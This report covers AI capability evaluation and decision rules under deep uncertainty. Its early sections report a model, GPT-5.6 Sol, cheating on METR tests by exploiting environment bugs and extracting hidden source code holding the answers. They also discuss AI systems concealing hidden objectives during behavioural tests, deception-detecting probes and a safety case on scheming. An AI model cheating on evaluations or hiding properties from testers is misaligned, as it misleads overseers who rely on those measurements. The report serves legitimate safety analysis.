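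Figures from OpenAI suggest that AI agents can handle much longer tasks on tests than at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents were completing 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. If success keeps falling with task length, the agents probably completed half of the tasks that would take a person about two hours. The Decoder reports that, months earlier, Mythos Preview had already reached the same 50% success rate on METR's tests for tasks of at least 16 hours. This comparison is rough because it compares OpenAI's agents with an Anthropic model and relies on OpenAI's own estimates. The agents' success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs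 finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can do on its own at work.

METR has since tried to make its tests more like research. In November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks don't have answers that a program can check, so METR has to rely more on its staff's judgement, which others may dispute.

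Finally, a system may behave differently in use than in a test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that narrow tests, contamination and differences between testing and use are not in themselves evidence of a hidden danger. They widen the range of what might be true in both directions.

### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

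| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Runs in which the model cheats can be counted as failures, left out, or counted as successes, and there is a case for each. METR normally counts them as failures, because a model that copies an answer has not shown that it can work the answer out. But the model may have cheated on tasks that it could have solved honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids this problem, but in this case it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. This is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes measures how often the model can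 get a passing mark by any means, which might interest someone worried about computer security but is a poor guide to whether the model can do research.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its usual confidence interval, 5 to 40 hours, excludes the other two estimates because it accounts for chance but not for the choice of scoring rule. METR also thought the wording of the instructions and prompts could affect how often a model cheats, so a slightly different test might have given different figures under every rule.

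The suite also had too few hard tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. To put an upper bound on a model's ability, testers need tasks that it fails. If it succeeds at nearly every task, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies beyond most of the data, and its position depends on a handful of results. This shortage was a problem before GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had an estimate of 12 hours with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

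METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This was a sensible use of background knowledge, and the conclusion was probably right. But the trend would be a poor guide to a model that departed from it, and the other scores came from OpenAI.

### The argument against behavioural tests

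Better tasks and more careful scoring would have improved METR's measurement. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that even with such improvements, testing could not verify some claims. On their reading, laws and official guidelines increasingly expect evidence that an AI system has no hidden objectives, is not prone to escape human control, and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe. Testers mostly try to establish these claims of absence by watching what the system does.

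Their central argument is that a system that hides a property throughout a test leaves the same record as a system that never had it. Nobody can tell the two systems apart from their records, and running the same kind of test 3,000 times instead of 60 does not help. The 3/n rule does not apply here, because the trials no longer represent what the system does outside the test.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they compare the access to a system that its evidence seems to require with the access that outside testers usually get. They conclude that every one of the 21 covers something that testers don't have enough access to check. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and questionnaires,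 comes closest to being fully checkable because it mostly covers narrow matters, such as whether a system is biased on a specified measure. Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary tests are often good enough for those.

Their account of what laws "demand" is less well supported. They describe California's SB-53, one of their main examples, as requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. That description does not include a duty to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. They infer that duty from what they think a meaningful report would have to show. They also concede that regulators often ask for documented procedures because proof is unattainable, and they checked only 4 of the 21 entries against the original legal text. Their argument still supports a narrower, useful warning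 that a legislator or journalist may mistake a completed report for proof of safety.

The argument from identical records is valid, but it applies only to a system that hides the property in every test. If a system revealed the property in 2% of tests, 150 independent tests would have about a 95% chance of detecting it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* adds that a system can escape detection only if it notices every distinction that its evaluator notices. An evaluator who notices more distinctions can therefore detect what an earlier one missed. The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on how likely perfect concealment is, and people disagree about how likely it is for present systems.

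Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If it does, the tests have a 70% chance of revealing it, and in the other 30% of cases the model hides the ability whatever the testers do. A clean result is certain if the model lacks the ability and 30% likely if it has it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3. A clean result therefore lowers the regulator's odds from 0.25 to 0.075, a probability of about 7%. Repeating the tests would not lower it further. Seth and Sankarapu are right that such tests cannot establish absence, but a fall from 20% to 7% may well change a decision.

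To go lower, the regulator needs a different kind of evidence. Seth and Sankarapu suggest examining a model's internal workings, for instance with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept from the numbers inside the model as it runs. They cite research in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, a probe would produce many false alarms where deception is rare. If 100 responses in 100,000 were deceptive, it would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones. Developers might also train a model in a way that stops the probe from flagging it but leaves the deception in place. Seth and Sankarapu recognise this risk and propose combining probes with two other methods in a voluntary trial, with the testers publishing the results even if the methods failed.

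Aviation and medicine manage with imperfect tests, but engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how AI systems do, and physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. This distinction is fair when testing AI systems for hidden objectives. It is weaker for ordinary reliability, because an AI system that reads scans can be tested for errors much like any other medical product.

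### What outsiders and later experience add

Outsiders can find flaws in an argument for safety even when they cannot test the system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers, working about one day a week for three months, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Doing so would require both a good understanding of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

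The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out runaway orders for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither failure required hiding anything, because the faulty code already had privileged access and ordinary checks failed to stop it. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm, but the CrowdStrike losses exceeded it in Britain alone. These cases show that a model could fail every test of stealth and still do great damage, though they do not show that Gemini was dangerous. The tests therefore supported a narrower conclusion than DeepMind had drawn from them.

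Researchers with closer access can make estimates that outsiders cannot. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them is another reason not to treat users' impressions as a measure of progress.

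Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could at least reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access remains at the company's discretion, which worries critics who doubt that METR can hold a company to account while needing its cooperation. Similarly, OpenAI reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reported that the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

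Records of a product in use can reveal failures that are too rare for any affordable test to find. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials. In 100,000 uses it would occur about 100 times. Even if users reported only one case in 20, the maker would expect five reports and have less than a 1% chance of receiving none. Monitoring works only if someone can recognise the failure, which is why hospitals could use Epic's first sepsis program for years before researchers compared its alerts with patients' outcomes. Monitoring is also of little use against a failure so severe that the first case would be a disaster.

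## Choosing without agreed probabilities

An organisation's staff may read a maker's claims and the available test results and still disagree about how likely the product is to work. They have to choose anyway, because waiting means doing without the product. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making such choices, and one small table can show how the rules work and where they lead to different choices.

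The organisation can adopt the product widely, run a limited pilot, or refuse it. The product may work as claimed, work poorly, or work but hide a serious flaw, such as one that lets outsiders alter patients' records. The payoffs put money, health and anything else that matters on a single scale, where 0 means carrying on without the product. The numbers are illustrative.

| Option | Works as claimed | Works poorly | Works but hides a serious flaw |
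|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt widely | 100 | −20 | −200 |
| Limited pilot | 60 | −10 | −40 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pilot is attractive under these payoffs because it brings 60% of the benefit of wide adoption with a fifth of the harm from a hidden flaw, even before counting what staff learn from it. The table also assumes that everyone agrees on the payoffs, because none of the rules can settle a dispute about them.

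### Four simple rules

*Maximin* picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Wide adoption could lose 200 and the pilot could lose 40, while refusing loses nothing, so maximin picks refusal. The statistician Abraham Wald brought the rule into the study of uncertain decisions in the 1940s. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, he adapted it from John von Neumann's theory of games by treating uncertainty as an opponent, "Nature", who answers every choice with the most harmful state. But a software flaw is present or absent before anyone decides whether to buy, so it can't be a response to that choice. Maximin also ignores gains. If a working product were worth 1 million instead of 100, the rule would still pick refusal, which is sensible only if the worst outcome is intolerable and the lost gains matter little.

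*Minimax regret* counts lost gains. An option's regret in a given state is how much less it yields than the best choice in that state. If the product works as claimed, the best choice is wide adoption, worth 100, so the pilot has a regret of 40 and refusing has a regret of 100. In the other two states, the best choice is to refuse.

| Option | Works as claimed | Works poorly | Works but hides a serious flaw | Largest regret |
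|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt widely | 0 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Limited pilot | 40 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Refuse | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the pilot. Sinn (1980) credits it to the economist Jürg Niehans (1948) and the statistician Leonard Savage (1951). The rule assumes that missing a gain of 100 is as bad as losing 100. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, recommends it for elected officials who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. That is a reason for officials to like the rule, but voters may care more about the outcome than about how the decision looks in hindsight.

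The rule of *equal weights*, often named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives each state the same probability and picks the option with the highest average payoff. The averages are −40 for wide adoption, about 3.3 for the pilot and 0 for refusing, so it also picks the pilot, but narrowly. If a hidden flaw made the pilot lose 51 instead of 40, the rule would pick refusal. The rule assumes that people who have no reason to think one state more likely than another should treat the states as equally likely, which is a much stronger claim than admitting that they do not know the probabilities.

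In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism, whose history *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The decision-maker chooses a weight *a* between 0 and 1 and scores each option as *a* times its best payoff plus (1 − *a*) times its worst:

- Adopt widely: 100*a* − 200(1 − *a*) = 300*a* − 200
- Limited pilot: 60*a* − 40(1 − *a*) = 100*a* − 40
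- Refuse: 0

Refusing scores highest if *a* is below 0.4, the pilot if *a* is between 0.4 and 0.8, and wide adoption if *a* is above 0.8. With *a* = 0, the rule is the same as maximin. Hurwicz's rule makes the decision-maker's optimism explicit, but evidence about the product cannot show what *a* should be. Colleagues who can't agree on the probability of a flaw will probably find it at least as hard to agree on how optimistic to be.

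### Where the rules break down

One way to choose between these rules is to list conditions, or axioms, that any sensible rule should meet and check which rules meet them. The mathematician John Milnor did this for RAND in *Games Against Nature* (1951), which came out as a book chapter in 1954. Each of the four rules breaks at least one condition that sounds reasonable.

| Condition | What must leave the ranking of options unchanged | Rules that break it |
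|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction | Adding another option | Minimax regret |
| Column duplication | Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs | Equal weights |
| Bonus invariance | Adding the same amount to every payoff in one state | Maximin, Hurwicz's rule |

Minimax regret breaks row adjunction if the organisation can also back a rival product, which would gain 80 if the first product has a hidden flaw and lose 50 otherwise. The best payoff if there is a flaw then rises from 0 to 80, so the pilot's regret in that state rises from 40 to 120. Refusal has a regret of 80 in that state, but its largest regret is still 100. The largest regret is 150 for backing the rival and 280 for wide adoption. Minimax regret therefore picks refusal instead of the pilot, although neither option has changed and nobody is going to back the rival. Whoever draws up the list of options can change the decision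 by adding one, without altering any facts about the product.

Defenders of minimax regret can accept a weaker condition. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, require that a new option leave the ranking of existing options unchanged unless it is better than all of them in at least one state. Minimax regret meets this condition. The rival product could change the choice because it was the best option if the first product had a flaw. The condition stops options that are never best from changing the ranking, but an unattractive option can still change it if it is best in one state.

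Equal weights have the same problem with the list of states. Suppose someone splits the hidden-flaw state into two with the same payoffs, one where outsiders can alter records and one where they can only read them. Each of the four states now has a probability of one quarter. The averages are −80 for wide adoption, −7.5 for the pilot and 0 for refusing, so the choice changes from the pilot to refusal. The organisation has learned nothing about the product, but describing the flaw in more detail has raised its probability from one third to one half.

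Maximin breaks bonus invariance. Suppose a competitor already uses the product and will take business worth 100 from the organisation if it works as claimed, whatever the organisation does. Every payoff in the column where the product works then falls by 100. The organisation can now lose 100 by refusing but still only 40 by running the pilot, so maximin switches to the pilot. The new payoffs are the regrets from the earlier table with minus signs in front, so maximin now gives the same answer as minimax regret. Maximin measures losses from a common zero in all states, while minimax regret measures them from the best available payoff in each state. The competitor has an odder effect under Hurwicz's rule, where a manager with *a* = 0.9 switches from adopting the product widely to refusing it.

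Hurwicz's rule and maximin also ignore every payoff between an option's best and worst. If wide adoption of a poorly working product paid 99 instead of −20, its Hurwicz score would not change. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains how conditions that look harmless lead to this result. Suppose there are three states and nobody knows anything about their probabilities. One option pays 0, 0 and 100, and another pays 100, 100 and 0. Each option pays the same in the first two states, so merging those states should make no difference. After the merger, the first option pays 0 and 100 and the second pays 100 and 0, so they are equally good because only the order differs. For the same reason, the option that pays 100, 100 and 0 is as good as one that pays 0, 100 and 100. So 0, 0, 100 is no worse than 0, 100, 100, which means the middle payoff doesn't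 affect the ranking.

This conclusion is hard to accept, since the option that pays 0, 100 and 100 is never worse than the other and is better in one state. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, uses a similar argument to prove that no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- If one option is never worse than another and sometimes better, it ranks higher.
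- Swapping the payoffs of two states does not matter when neither state is judged more probable.
- Splitting a state does not change the ranking.
- Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Equal weights satisfy all of these conditions except the one about splitting states, and Gustafsson argues that any plausible rival must also violate that one. The usual objection to equal weights therefore applies to too many rules to be decisive. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), a sequel to the history of Hurwicz's rule, suggests widening that rule to include the middle payoffs. If every payoff counts, the rule can satisfy the first condition, but by Gustafsson's proof it must then violate another.

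None of this makes the division of states less arbitrary. Gustafsson tentatively suggests separating two states only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, though he admits this would probably produce an enormous number of states. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, thinks the results would be absurd. In his example, someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, can imagine many other colours for the next one. If they treated each colour as a separate state with equal weight, they would bet that the next raven will not be black.

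Comparing axioms therefore does not settle which rule to use, because people also disagree about which axioms matter. The TU Delft slides treat row adjunction as particularly important and column duplication as not important at all, and so favour equal weights. Someone who cares about both can be led to maximin. In the proof that Puppe and Schlag summarise, Milnor first uses symmetry and row adjunction to show that the order of an option's payoffs does not matter. He then uses column duplication to show that only the best and worst payoffs matter. Finally he adds convexity, the condition that tossing a coin between two equally good options is at least as good as taking either one, which leaves only the worst payoff. Puppe and Schlag found a gap in the proof, which needs the range of possible payoffs in each state to overlap with the others. If every possible payoff in a boom is higher than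 every possible payoff in a recession, a firm can meet Milnor's axioms by considering only its payoff in the recession or only its payoff in the boom.

### One best guess

Schwarz doubts that anyone is ever truly unable to assign probabilities, even vague ones, and thinks the rules for choosing without them are all terrible. In his example, two people find a discarded plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed with certain letters in green ink, in which case the other must pay a penny. Under maximin, the second person should refuse, because losing a penny is worse than losing nothing. A sensible person would accept, even without statistics on the contents of plastic bags, because they have at least a rough idea that such a tetrahedron is very improbable.

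Savage gave the formal version of this case in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed axioms for consistent choice and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as though they had a single probability for each state and chose the option with the highest *expected value*, the average payoff weighted by those probabilities. One axiom is that states in which two options have the same payoff should not affect the choice between them. *On rereading Savage* (2021) cites the statistician Dennis Lindley's demand that people who reject the conclusion say which axioms they reject. The demand is fair, because objecting that the probabilities are "made up" does not explain why an organisation should be willing to choose inconsistently.

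A single probability can also make a disagreement easier to discuss. Suppose everyone accepts a probability of 0.6 that the product works as claimed. Call the probability of a hidden flaw *q*, which leaves 0.4 − *q* for a product that works poorly. The expected values are then:

- Adopt widely: 60 − 20(0.4 − *q*) − 200*q* = 52 − 180*q*
- Limited pilot: 36 − 10(0.4 − *q*) − 40*q* = 32 − 30*q*
- Refuse: 0

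The two formulas are equal when 20 = 150*q*, or *q* ≈ 0.133. Wide adoption is better if the probability of a flaw is below this value, and the pilot is better if it is above. If one colleague puts the probability at 0.15 and another puts it at 0.30, they don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should choose the pilot. A colleague whose best guess is 0.10 should choose wide adoption, which has an expected value of 34, against 29 for the pilot.

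The philosopher John Broome accepts that evidence about climate change does not fix precise probabilities, but advises policymakers to make their best guess and maximise expected value anyway. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) reply in *Tough enough?* that the best policy under that guess may be disastrous under other probabilities the evidence permits. If the evidence equally supports a 0.30 chance of a flaw, wide adoption has an expected value of −2 at that probability, 25 less than the pilot. If 0.05 were the better estimate, choosing the pilot would lose only 12.5 in expected value.

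A follower of Savage can answer part of this worry. The right probability to use is an average of all the values a person takes seriously, weighted by how seriously they take each, rather than the value that seems most likely. Someone who gives equal credence to 0.05 and 0.30 should use 0.175 and choose the pilot. Much of the caution that critics want would therefore follow from ordinary expected value if people included the unpleasant possibilities in their estimates. But people must still choose the weights, and under deep uncertainty they may be unable to do so or to agree on them.

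### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that reasonable people sometimes do not act as though they had a single probability. In his example, there are two urns with 100 balls each. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A person chooses a colour and an urn, draws a ball, and wins $100 if it has the chosen colour. Many people have no preference between red and black but would much rather draw from the urn whose contents they know.

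No single probability explains both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn whether betting on red or on black must think that the chance of each color in the unknown urn is below 50%. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

Many people prefer the known urn, but the decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that they have no reason to pay extra for it, because a coin toss can remove the disadvantage of the unknown urn. If a person tosses a fair coin and bets on red for heads and black for tails, the chance of winning is exactly 50% whatever the urn contains. This works when someone can bet on either colour on equal terms. An organisation considering a new product rarely can, because few of its options would benefit it if the product has a flaw. It therefore has to bear the uncertainty, and Ellsberg's bettors at least show that disliking this uncertainty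 is different from being confused about the odds.

### A range of probabilities

The organisation might use a *set of priors*, a range of probability assignments that the evidence permits, instead of a single probability. For example, it might keep the probability that the product works as claimed at 0.6 and accept any probability of a hidden flaw from 0.05 to 0.30.

| Probability of a hidden flaw | Adopt widely | Limited pilot | Refuse |
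|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43 | 30.5 | 0 |
| 0.133 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −2 | 23 | 0 |

The pilot has a higher expected value than refusal at every point in the range, so colleagues who disagree about how likely the flaw is can still agree not to refuse the product. To choose between the pilot and wide adoption, they need another rule. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed choosing the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Wide adoption can fall to −2 and the pilot to 23, while refusal stays at 0, so *maxmin expected utility* favours the pilot. The rule also fits the choices of Ellsberg's bettors. If they think the share of red balls in the unknown urn might be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour has a worst expected value of $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

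Gilboa and Schmeidler answered Lindley's demand by naming the axiom they rejected. The standard *independence* axiom requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed with the same third option, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether the person gets the original option or the third. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same payoff in every state, because other mixtures can remove uncertainty. Raiffa's trick of mixing a bet on red with a bet on black turns two uncertain bets into an even chance, which mixing either bet with a fixed sum of money does not do. They also assume *uncertainty aversion*, meaning that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

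How cautious this rule is depends on the width of the range. If the set contains only one probability for each state, the rule is the same as maximising expected value. If it contains every possible probability assignment, the worst one gives the worst state a probability of 1, and the rule becomes maximin. Between these extremes, changing the range can change the answer. Lowering its upper end from 0.30 to 0.12 would make the rule pick wide adoption, but moving the lower end would have no effect. The answer also depends heavily on fixing the probability of a working product at 0.6. If the evidence permitted a figure below about 0.27 together with a 0.30 chance of a flaw, the pilot's worst expected value would be negative and the rule would pick refusal. An organisation that has heard only the vendor's claims may have little basis for ruling out a figure that low.

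Mogensen and Thorstad object that maxmin expected utility gives the most pessimistic probabilities too much influence. Suppose two tax policies do equally well when markets work perfectly and equally badly when markets fail severely, but one does much better when markets fail moderately. That policy seems more robust, yet the rule would favour the other if it did slightly better in the most severe case. A version that also counts each option's highest expected value, as Hurwicz's rule does with payoffs, has the same problem. In this report's example, that version would pick wide adoption if it gave the highest value a weight of more than two thirds.

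Other rules use the whole range of probabilities but do not always settle the choice. The most permissive rule allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range, so it allows both wide adoption and the pilot. A strict rule allows only an option that is best for every probability in the range, and no option here meets that test. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the probabilities to members of a committee. The permissive rule lets any one member approve an option, and the strict rule lets any one member block it. Mogensen and Thorstad would prefer a rule that considered how many members supported or opposed an option.

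### Good enough across many futures

Robust decision making, which Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, examines how options perform across a wide range of possibilities. In an early application described by Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert (2000) compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They built a computer model of how people choose energy technologies. Because there were too many combinations of assumptions to examine them all, they searched for a representative set of 1,611. They then varied the five assumptions that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret.

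The combination could do better than the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the technologies became cheaper with scale or people learned about them by using them. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of these departures from standard economic assumptions. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. As with the 0.133 threshold in the product example, people could use the map without agreeing on exact probabilities, as long as they agreed on which side of a boundary the probabilities fell.

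Researchers in this field often say that the method is for exploring a problem and does not determine the best strategy. But they also recommend a rule called *robust satisficing*. Satisficing means looking for something good enough instead of the best. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes that people first ask what outcome would be good enough and then choose the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. In the product example, the organisation could set a minimum expected value and find how much of the range from 0.05 to 0.30 keeps each option at or above that minimum.

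| Minimum expected value | Adopt widely | Limited pilot | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% of the range | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 51% | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 29% | 7% | 0% |

With a minimum of 20, the pilot is the clear choice. A minimum of 30 favours the riskier option, because the pilot reaches 30 only when a flaw is very improbable. With a minimum of 0, the pilot and refusal tie, although the pilot has a higher expected value throughout. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest handling such ties by applying robust satisficing first and then eliminating options that are worse than another satisfactory one. This removes refusal but does not help anyone choose between minimums of 20 and 30. A hospital that must cover a fixed cost may have a natural minimum, but many organisations do not, and for them setting one is as much a matter of judgement as setting the weight in Hurwicz's rule.

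Mogensen and Thorstad examine at length a deeper difficulty with the percentages. Saying that wide adoption is good enough over 51% of the range requires a way to measure the range, and the table gives equal stretches of it equal weight. That looks like assigning a probability to each value of *q*. If it is, Savage's argument applies: a person who is unsure which probability is right, but can say how likely each is, should average them. The average here is 0.175, a single probability of the kind robust satisficing was supposed to avoid. At that probability the pilot is worth 26.75 and wide adoption 20.5, so a person who set the minimum at 30 and adopted widely would be choosing the option that is worse by their own estimate.

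Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible way around this problem. Weights on a set of probabilities are themselves probabilities only if exactly one member of the set is correct. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, the correct opinion is equally vague and the whole range represents it. No single value of *q* in the range would then be correct, so the weights would not be probabilities. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that writers on deep uncertainty regularly call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that they believe a correct one exists. The argument also fails if analysts count futures instead of probabilities, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds is then very close to giving the futures equal weights, and the result likewise depends on how someone has divided them up.

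Someone who accepts a way of measuring the range still needs a reason to prefer an option that is good enough in most of it to one that is best in the largest part of it. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed choosing the latter in 1966. In the product example, the pilot is best over two thirds of the range and wide adoption over one third, so Starr's rule picks the pilot. But if the organisation considers three versions of the pilot, each best over an equal part of those two thirds, then each is best over only about 22% of the range, and the rule picks wide adoption, with 33%. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which similar candidates split the vote. Robust satisficing resembles *approval voting*, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so similar pilots do not take votes from one another.

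This defence works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. Lempert and his colleagues usually define a good enough option as one with small regret, partly so that decisions will not look foolish in retrospect. But regret depends on the list of options, so adding an option can again change which of the old ones ranks highest. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute standard, especially for catastrophes. If the Earth became too hot to support life, that would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it and everyone's regret was therefore zero. Their argument is convincing for such outcomes. For a hospital buying software, regret may be the more useful measure, because its managers have to answer for benefits that their patients missed and patients at other hospitals received.

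Mogensen and Thorstad do not claim to have vindicated robust satisficing. They point out that another voting method might be better than approval voting, and that no one has yet seen how well robust satisficing works for the long-term policies for which its supporters recommend it. Those supporters have studied how people use and perceive their methods, but the outcomes of century-long policies are still far off.

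Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap theory* is another form of robust satisficing. The decision-maker starts with a best estimate and calculates how wrong it could be before an option stopped being good enough. Suppose the estimated probability of a flaw is 0.10 and the minimum expected value is 20. Wide adoption stays good enough until the probability reaches about 0.18, an error of about 0.08. The pilot stays good enough up to 0.40, an error of 0.30, so it is the more robust choice. This calculation does not require measuring a set of probabilities or deciding where the set ends.

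Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, objects that info-gap theory searches outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. A plan that fails only in a narrow band close to the estimate would score worse than one that succeeds only close to it. Sniedovich also argues that the theory is a version of maximin, since it requires an option to be good enough in the worst case within a given distance of the estimate. Ben-Haim answers that he is not looking for the worst outcome overall, which may have no limit. The theory's defenders add that people reasonably want to know how wrong their best estimate can be before a plan fails. That is useful to know, but it supports a decision only if there is some reason to expect the truth to lie near the estimate. In the product example, the estimate of 0.10 would need better support than the vendor's information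 sheet.

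## When to plan for the worst case

People who cannot defend their best estimate of how likely a product is to have a hidden flaw can choose an option they could live with if it does. This is a decision rule, and it lets them keep an open mind about whether the flaw exists. They may be tempted to go further and believe that it does, but that is a claim about the product, and the harm a flaw would do is not evidence for it.

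People who buy fire insurance do not usually expect their house to burn down. The philosopher Per Sandin similarly distinguishes precaution from pessimism. He defines taking a precaution against a harm as acting with the intention of preventing it, without being certain it will happen, and with good reasons to think that it might happen and that the action might help.

People who follow the "1% doctrine" confuse believing the worst with preparing for it. Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, calls the doctrine one of the clearest examples of worst-case thinking and attributes it to Dick Cheney. As US vice president, Cheney reportedly held that if there was a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as though it were certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would cost 1,000 and that some response would prevent it. If the chance of an attack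 is 1%, the response is worth 10, but a government that treats the attack as certain would pay up to 1,000. The same government could screen cargo for radioactive material at a cost of 5 without believing an attack was coming.

### An opponent who looks for the weakest point

Worst-case planning makes most sense against an opponent. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause its users no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Under *Kerckhoffs's principle*, only the key has to stay secret, because users can change a key much more easily than a whole system. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also assumed that the enemy knows the system in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and also realistic in the long run, since users must expect an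 enemy to find out how their system works.

Kerckhoffs and Shannon assumed that the enemy knows how a cipher works but does not have the key. This worst case is severe, but it still leaves the designer something useful to do, because no cipher could protect a message from an enemy who also had the key.

An opponent changes the value of the options in the illustrative product table. Suppose a hidden flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, and that this would happen to one buyer in 20 if nobody were looking for the flaw. Wide adoption of a flawed product would then be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85. If criminals search for the flaw and find it, the same choice is worth −200. Wald's hostile "Nature" models criminals who search for flaws fairly well, but it is a poor model of a software bug itself.

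An attacker can choose which flaw to exploit but can't create one, so whether the product has a flaw is still a matter of probability. Attackers also have their own aims and limited time. A thief who wants patients' payment details is unlikely to spend a year learning to alter their blood test results.

### Losses that nobody can undo

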